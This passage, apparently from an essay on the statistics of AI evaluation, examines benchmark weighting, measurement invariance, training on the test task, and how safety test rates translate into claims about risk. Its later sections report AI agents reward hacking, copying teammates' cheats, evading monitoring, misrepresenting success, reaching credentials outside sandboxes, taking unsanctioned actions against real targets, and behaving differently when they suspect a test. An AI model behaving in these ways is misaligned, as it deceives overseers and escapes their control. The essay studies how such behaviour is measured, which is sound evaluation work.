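Neither weighting is neutral. Weighting benchmarks by their number of metrics favors those with more metrics, whether or not their subjects matter more, while equal weights let a benchmark with a single negative metric count as much as one with 109.

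On positive metrics, the order of all ten models was the same under both weightings, but Terra led Luna by only 0.2 points. Leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy put Luna ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points, so even with every benchmark included, the data did not establish which model was ahead. On negative metrics, Terra led by 2.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.8, and it still led when any single benchmark was left out.

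Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing weights. If one model scores at least as high as another on every test, it ranks at least as high under win rates, pairwise majority and averages with any positive weights, even if the evaluator leaves out a test. On HELM Long Context, this holds for 25 of the 55 pairs of models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, though some of the leads are small enough to be due to chance. The order within each of the other 30 pairs depends on the rule, so an evaluator who ranks them should state the rule and the weights, and for win rates also the set of models compared.

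## Whether the size of a gap holds across tests and model families

If a test favours some models, no choice of weights or ranking rule can correct for that. When a developer has trained its models on exercises that resemble the test, part of their lead comes from that training and may disappear on another test of the same subject.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the measured property in the same way for every group of test takers, here every model family. In item response theory, this means that two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, whichever families they belong to. If models of equal ability from different families have different chances of answering a question correctly, psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). A difference between two families' average scores is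 not in itself DIF, because one family may really be better.

Two invented model families, P and Q, each have a small model with ability 0 and a large model with ability 1. All the questions have difficulty 0 on the Rasch scale. Q's developer has trained its models on many multiple-choice questions, which adds 1 to their log-odds of success in that format.

| Model | Ability | Written answers | Multiple choice |
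|---|---|---|---|
| P small | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| P large | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Q small | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Q large | 1 | 73% | 88% |

The families tie on the written test. On the multiple-choice test, Q's small model scores 23 points higher than P's small model and ties with P's large one. With slightly more practice, it would outscore P's large model, which has higher ability. Gaps within a family are more consistent across the tests. In both families and both formats, the large model's odds of success are 2.7 times the small model's, although Q's gap in percentage points shrinks from 23 on the written test to 15 on the multiple-choice test.

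To compare a gap within P with a gap within Q, an evaluator needs questions that discriminate equally well in both families. To compare a P model directly with a Q model, the evaluator also needs questions that are equally difficult for both families. In this example, practice made the questions unequal in difficulty, but they still discriminated equally well in both families.

An evaluator looks for DIF by estimating each question's difficulty separately for each group. The two sets of estimates have different zeros, so the evaluator aligns them using "anchor" questions, which are assumed to be equally difficult for both groups, and then looks for questions whose difficulties still differ. If every question is multiple choice, none stands out, and Q's practice looks like one logit of extra ability. Adding written questions would expose the problem, but someone would still have to decide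 which format is fair.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this analysis to language models, with languages as the groups. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, an average of 48% of the tested questions showed significant DIF relative to English, and difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 logits. On MMLU the averages were 32% and 1.50 logits, and the share of affected questions ranged by language from 21% to 69%, with the highest share in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. A model may therefore score ten points lower in Swahili than in English because the questions are harder in Swahili. These results are good reason not to assume invariance, but the study does not measure how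 badly invariance fails between model families.

That is harder to test because families are small. The 61 models that Zhang and colleagues ranked came from six families, or about ten each. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates of question difficulty than a large human sample, and that querying one model repeatedly does not create new test takers. The paper gets more information from each answer by recording the probability that a model gives to the correct option, instead of only whether the model was right. Another approach is to change how much practice the models have had and measure how the gaps change.

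### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on the benchmark's questions. They can add exercises in the same format to the training data, or choose the training data that gives better benchmark results. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination, where the test questions end up in the training data. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it may explain why one model family seems better than another.

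They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained later, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at around that time. To compare the two groups at equal training compute, they fitted the equation

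accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the score from guessing, C is training compute and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

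Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced this kind of lead deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the difference again fell to about half a point.

Their most direct evidence about practice comes from asking the same questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model is given four options and picks one. In the "cloze" format, it is given only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The table shows the newer models' lead on MMLU, on the school science questions of ARC Challenge, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

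| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Cloze | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| ARC Challenge | 12 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | 11 points | Not significant | Not significant |

This resembles the invented example of P and Q. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know more of the answers. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain their lead on ARC and HellaSwag, because it appeared only when the format changed.

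The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on six hundred thousand worked examples can teach a model both mathematics and the format of a test, so the older models may have gained a skill that the newer ones already had. If so, the 19-point lead reflected a real difference in mathematical skill between the models as released, and equal training removed it.

Fine-tuning removed the order of the model families as well as the gaps between them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks at equal compute, and no Pythia model beat random guessing. Afterward, the three families followed similar trends and none was clearly superior.

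Some progress remained after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best accuracy at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. Fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, leaving about a sixth and a fifth of the apparent advance. The newer models also tended to be smaller for the same training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion.

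Similar results held for another 36 instruction and chat models and, to varying degrees, on five more benchmarks. All of these models are now old, so the figures cannot be applied to current ones, but developers still have an incentive to train for the tests that customers look at.

### Fresh questions and faulty ones

Writing new questions is the usual check for contamination. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of new problems that imitated GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time lost little. Unequal losses change the gaps between models and can change their order. If a model with a five-point lead loses eight points and the other loses none, the first model ends up three points behind.

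New questions in the same format remove only the advantage of having seen the answers. A model family trained on questions in that format still benefits from its familiarity with the format, so a gap that persists on new questions may still disappear in another format.

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent changes the code, and automated tests decide whether the change solves the problem. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the slow progress. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests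 that rejected correct solutions. It also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated.

At least 16% of the benchmark's problems are faulty. If two models that score 74.9% and 80.9% both fail every faulty problem, removing those problems raises the ratio of their error rates from 1.3 to 3.2. But a model that remembers the official solution may pass even a faulty test, so some of the higher-scoring model's six-point lead may come from memory. An audit of the problems cannot measure how much each model family gained from memory, so it gives reason to doubt the gaps but not enough information to correct them.

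Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026 it substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, so differences between Epoch scores from before and after the upgrade may come partly from the scaffold.

### METR's revised tasks

METR's change of tasks in January 2026 gives a clearer view of what happens to sizes, because it published old and new time horizons for the same models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to new testing software. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these seven (in minutes):

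| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These seven models stayed in exactly the same order, but the ratios between them changed. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times, and GPT-5's went from 16 times that of the later GPT-4 to 59 times. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ again.)

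The three Claude models gained 7% to 18%, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 gained 29% and 55%. The new tasks may have suited OpenAI's recent models better, but with so few models the difference could easily be chance. Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide (110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5).

The growth rate in doublings also depends on the set of tasks. Since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one, or about 26% more doublings per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

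### From passing tests to usable code

A benchmark lead matters to a software team only if it holds up when the team applies its own standards. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review code changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included that the code was poor, broke other parts of the project or failed at its main function, daily.dev reports.

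The approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Whether this changes the gaps between models depends on how the losses are distributed. Suppose two invented models pass the tests on 40% and 60% of problems:

| Effect of human review | Approved changes | Difference | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 60% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Each model loses half its passes | 20%, 30% | 10 | 1.5 |
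| Each model loses 24 points | 16%, 36% | 20 | 2.25 |
| The weaker loses half its passes, the stronger two-thirds | 20%, 20% | 0 | 1 |

The ratio between two models' scores stays the same if both fall by the same proportion, and the difference stays the same if both fall by the same number of points. Unequal losses can remove the lead. The actual losses differed by model, with maintainers rejecting between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, according to LeadDev.

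METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on the models' abilities, because the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback. It also found weaker evidence that approval rates improved more slowly than automated scores. Automatic and human judgement also differed outside SWE-bench. In other work by METR, agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

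### Developers' working speed

Time horizons grew quickly in 2025. On METR's new version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, which it added in December, has one 5.3 times as long. Over roughly the same period, METR measured how much AI tools changed the speed of experienced open-source developers.

The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports these effects on the time that tasks took:

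| Group | Effect of allowing AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, from August 2025: 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, tasks with AI went from taking 1.19 times as long as tasks without it to 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. This factor need not match the 5.3-fold growth in horizons, because a developer's speed depends not only on the length of tasks AI can do but also on the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. The intervals are also wide enough that both groups in the later study could have been slower with AI.

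Selection makes the later results even harder to interpret. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the tasks with the largest speed-ups. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

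METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. It thinks developers probably gain more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The case that the gain increased is therefore much stronger than the case that it increased by any particular factor.

People can also work faster without producing proportionately more value, for example when AI changes which tasks they choose. A developer who uses an agent to build a minor feature in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast on it, but might not have built it otherwise. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, defining speed as the difference in how long tasks take and value as what the person, team or leadership would find valuable.

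METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two AI models, not work with and without AI. It also applies to only one task and one level of performance, and could differ at a lower or higher level.

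A gain in coding productivity can lead to a smaller gain in a company's software output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Two firms could therefore get different gains from the same model if one had more capacity for review.

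### Cases where sizes carried over

Some gaps stayed about the same size. On ImageNet, AlexNet trailed the best model by 26 percentage points on the original photographs and by 28 on the new ones, even though every model's accuracy dropped.

METR found another case when it ran three models on its new tasks with both its old and new testing software. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. With either software, o3's horizon was about 2.1 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On the old tasks, however, switching to the new software reduced that ratio from 1.7 to 1.3. GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, had scored significantly higher with the old software, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them.

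Fine-tuning the models equally also made accuracy follow training compute more closely. Among the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, a linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of training compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples. After fine-tuning, each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points in every model family.

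In all these cases, either the models had similar preparation for the test, through the same training images or fine-tuning data, or METR gave the same models the same tasks twice. The scoring rule did not change, and any new tasks closely followed the old procedure. The scores also have to be clearly above the floor, unlike those of the Pythia models before fine-tuning, which were all at chance on MMLU regardless of size.

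## Safety test rates and the claim that risk was halved

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the share of test runs in which it does something harmful falls from 2% to 1%. The model failed half as often in the test, and this ratio is valid because failures are counts. But "risk was halved" is usually a claim about harm when the model is in use, which depends on more than the test rate.

### From a test rate to expected harm

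Expected harm is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = r × k × N × h.

Here r is the failure rate in the test, k is the failure rate in use divided by r, N is the number of exposures (occasions in use on which the model could fail), and h is the average harm per failure. Halving r halves the expected harm if the product kNh stays the same. The developer does not need to know that product, because it cancels out of the ratio of new to old expected harm, but does need reason to think it has not changed.

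The next table follows an invented agent that at first fails a tenth as often in use as in the test.

| Situation | r | k | N | h | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2% | 0.1 | 1 million | $100 | $200,000 |
| Only the test rate changes | 1% | 0.1 | 1 million | $100 | $100,000 |
| Customers also use the agent three times as much | 1% | 0.1 | 3 million | $100 | $300,000 |
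| Retraining helps only in tests | 1% | 0.2 | 1 million | $100 | $200,000 |
| Retraining prevents mainly the mild failures | 1% | 0.1 | 1 million | $180 | $180,000 |

If use triples, total harm rises even though each use is half as risky. This could easily happen, because people may give more work to a model that tests well.

The value of k depends on both the model and the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test of the model without safeguards would give both the same r, but their rates in use could differ a lot.

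Tests can also have fewer restrictions than normal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of general-release models such as Fable 5. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Fable 5 takes such actions in normal use. It is also imprecise for the test itself, because 43 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

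Rates measured in real use are hard to compare even with each other. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. Anthropic, writing about Claude Mythos 5.1, reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output, and a session can contain hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include at least one such action. The two reports' rates are therefore closer than they look, although they cover different behaviours.

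Harm per failure varies widely too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported, with severity ratings by a language model:

| Severity | Share of incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3% | 121 |
| Significant | 17% | 618 |
| Minor | 38% | 1,373 |
| Negligible | 41% | 1,468 |
| No rating | 1% | 27 |

A fix that prevented all the negligible incidents and a quarter of the minor ones would halve the total but prevent none of the significant or severe incidents. The severity levels are only ordinal, so calculating expected harm also requires a value for each. If a significant incident is ten times as bad as a minor one and a severe incident is 100 times as bad, the 121 severe incidents cause about 62% of the harm. The reports are unverified, and people probably report bad incidents more often than trivial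 ones, but the calculation shows that a small group of failures can cause most of the harm.

Each failure may also do more harm as models improve. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if its rate stays constant, since more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### Relative and absolute reductions

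A fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% and a fall from 60% to 30% both halve it, but the first prevents one failure per 100 uses and the second prevents 30. Suppose each failure costs $50 and the fix adds $1 to the cost of every use. The fix then loses 50 cents per use in the first case and saves $14 per use in the second. A user who knows only that failures were halved cannot tell whether the fix is worth buying, or whether the model still fails 30% of the time.

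Measuring a drop in a low failure rate also takes far more test runs. If a model fails in 20 of 1,000 runs before a change and 10 of 1,000 after it, the best estimate is that the rate was halved. But the 95% confidence interval for the old rate divided by the new one runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the rate may not have fallen at all. For a drop from 60% to 30%, 100 runs before and 100 after are enough to give an interval of 1.4 to 2.8. Developers' best models often have low failure rates, so claims about how much those rates fell are the hardest to support.

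### What an attack success rate estimates

Many safety tests measure how well a system resists attempts to make it misbehave. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these attempts that a judge, either a person or a program, counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often draw conclusions that ASRs do not support.

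They treat an ASR as an estimate of a defined quantity, the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and the conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information. Two ASRs can be compared meaningfully if they meet two conditions:

1. **Conceptual coherence.** The probabilities that the ASRs estimate are worth comparing.
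2. **Measurement validity.** Each ASR measures its probability accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a clinical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard one survive for three. Comparing these rates to judge the new treatment makes no sense because they cover different periods, and recruiting more patients won't fix that.

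They found the same mistake in an earlier study, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% came from a single response to each. If each response to a prompt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

A measurement can be invalid because the prompts labeled harmful are harmless. One set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Another category in the set covered political activities that OpenAI's policy supposedly forbade. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of its ten prompts would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine. The study that used these prompts had reported attack success rates above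 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Harmless prompts that every system answers also bring the ratio between ASRs closer to 1, as easy questions do with scores on a capability benchmark. If 20 of 100 prompts are harmless and two systems answer all of them, but the first also answers eight harmful prompts and the second answers four, their ASRs are 28% and 24%. The second system gave half as many harmful answers, but its ASR is only a seventh lower.

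### How errors by the judge change the ratio

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the average result, which one can rearrange as

measured rate = f + (d − f) × true rate,

where d is the share of harmful responses that the judge detects and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If d and f are the same for two systems, the order of the systems survives as long as d is larger than f, but the ratio between their rates does not.

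If a judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it measures true rates of 2% and 1% as 6.7% and 5.85%, so a real halving looks like a 13% reduction. An evaluator who knows the judge's false alarm rate can subtract it from both figures. The results, 1.7% and 0.85%, again differ by a factor of two.

If the judge's error rates differ between systems, even the ranking of the systems can be wrong. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge detects 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. In practice, researchers noticed that their judges often misclassified a distinctive safe response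 from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

Human review can remove the false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each case of successful cheating that its software found in records of AI agents. If the software misses the same share of every model's cheating, the ratio between two models' cheating rates is unaffected. But NIST warns against reading its figures as absolute claims about any model, and UK AISI describes its cheating rates as lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

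If a monitor misses some cheating, the measured rate is only a lower bound on the true rate, and the difference between two such rates can overstate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model both cheat in 10% of runs, and a monitor catches 80% of the old model's cheating but only 40% of the new model's, which is subtler. The measured rate falls from 8% to 4%, even though both models cheat equally often.

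### Repeated tries

If a system fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 100 tries, this chance is 87% for a system with a 2% failure rate per try and 63% for one with a 1% rate, so the ratio between the two systems falls from 2 to 1.4.

Whether the ratio of 2 or 1.4 is relevant depends on the threat. If each failure does separate damage, such as deleting a file, the number of failures matters, and the ratio is 2 because the systems average two failures and one failure over 100 tries. If a single failure is enough, as when an attacker needs dangerous instructions only once, the chance of at least one failure matters, and the ratio over 100 tries is 1.4. Measured by the attacker's effort, however, the ratio is still 2, since the first success takes 50 tries on average at 2% and 100 at 1%.

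Failures often cluster on particular prompts, just as Nguyen and Fithian found that AI agents' successes cluster on particular METR tasks. Suppose the 2% system fails only on a tenth of the prompts, where it fails 20% of the time, while the 1% system fails 1% of the time on every prompt. The next table shows the share of prompts on which each system fails at least once.

| Tries per prompt | 2% on every prompt | 20% on a tenth of prompts | 1% on every prompt |
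|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 63% |

The system that fails twice as often per try becomes the safer one from the tenth try on if its failures are clustered on a few prompts. After 100 tries per prompt, attackers have got through on 10% of its prompts, compared with 63% for its rival. Readers can't detect this reversal if an evaluator publishes only the average failure rate per try, but they could if it published the rate for each prompt.

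Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings that control how a model picks its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses varied much more, because under some settings the successes were spread over more prompts.

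They also gave one model each of the 160 prompts 50 times, without any attack method, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The earlier study had reported 31% for single responses to the same prompts and 88% for its best attack method. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the attack methods' apparent power may have come from counting the best of about 50 tries.

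Attempts also stop being independent when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

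A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave. In a team of 100 agents that each have a 2% chance of starting to cheat on their own, the chance of at least one cheat for others to copy is 87%. Halving the individual rate to 1% lowers that chance to 63%, so a developer who halved cheating in solo tests would have reduced it by only about a quarter.

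### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety results, in December 2026. Its measure of cheating is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

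Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so Astra cheated less than Flash on these scenarios. The ratio between their rates, 79, is much less certain because its denominator is so small. If Astra's true rate were 1.6%, the ratio would fall to 39, but the difference would fall only from 62.0 to 61.2 percentage points.

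Some neighbouring ranks are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if Astra's rate is exactly 0.8%, Opus 5.5 could cheat anywhere from 1.5 to almost ten times as often.

Gray Swan's other tests show how much a ratio can depend on the type of failure. For chemical and biological misuse, the figures are the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards.

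| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | Neon ÷ Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 10 |
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 2.1 |

These three models rank in the same order on every test, but Neon's rate is two to ten times Astra's, depending on the test. Rankings can also change from one kind of test to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. On cheating, Google's Gemini 4 models ranked behind seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

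Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public try to break through models' safeguards. In November 2026, participants succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The success rate was 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant, which is 38 times as high. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 26% of the time against the most resistant model and almost always against the least resistant, which is only about four times as often.

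The attempts were probably not independent. If each had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. Many probably made only a few attempts, but skill must also have mattered, so the contest's rate depends on who took part. In an earlier contest, participants broke the models 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The models, targets and participants had all changed by the later contest, so the drop to 2.8% does not show that models became a fifth safer.

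### The sandbox test and test awareness

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

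Mythos 5.2 clearly did this less often than Mythos 5 in the test, by a factor of about 13. The test gives no real grounds for ranking Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5, because distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model. A single test also doesn't measure a model's general safety. For example, by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5, a broader automated assessment had found that its level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

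The size of the improvement also depends on which event the evaluator counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier ones. Counting every time a model reached outside would therefore give a much higher rate, and probably a smaller improvement, than counting only the misbehaviour that followed.

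A more serious difficulty is that models may recognise the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, k is higher than it would otherwise be.

A low overall rate of misbehaviour can put hardly any limit on how often a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves in 3.1% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, its rate in those scenarios is 78%, twice the 39% of Mythos 5. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests.

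A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, because it can consider the possibility and dismiss it. It may also behave worse because it thinks that nothing real is at stake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI checked whether this second possibility explained Mythos 5's behaviour when it replayed the incident from its cybersecurity test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

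If suspicion lowered both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them would be unchanged. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The sandbox results are good evidence of a large improvement under test conditions, but weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 in use. They do not support the claim that it is 13 times as safe.

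### When a safety ratio is justified

A ratio such as "risk was halved" is best supported by comparing one system before and after a change, with the same prompts, number of tries and judge, and a stated threat. Most of the factors the evaluator doesn't know then have a good chance of cancelling out. For example, if the system misbehaves three times as often in the test as in normal work, both before and after the change, a halved test rate still means a halved rate in use.

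*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to this design. Each of 22 models attempted the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors examined each of the 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating. These rates support a claim about the size of the effect, namely that the warning prevented about three-quarters of the cheating on these tasks.

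The average does not apply to every model. Four models cheated more after a warning. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of these increases could be due to chance. A company that uses only one of the models would need more runs of that model to tell how a warning affects it.

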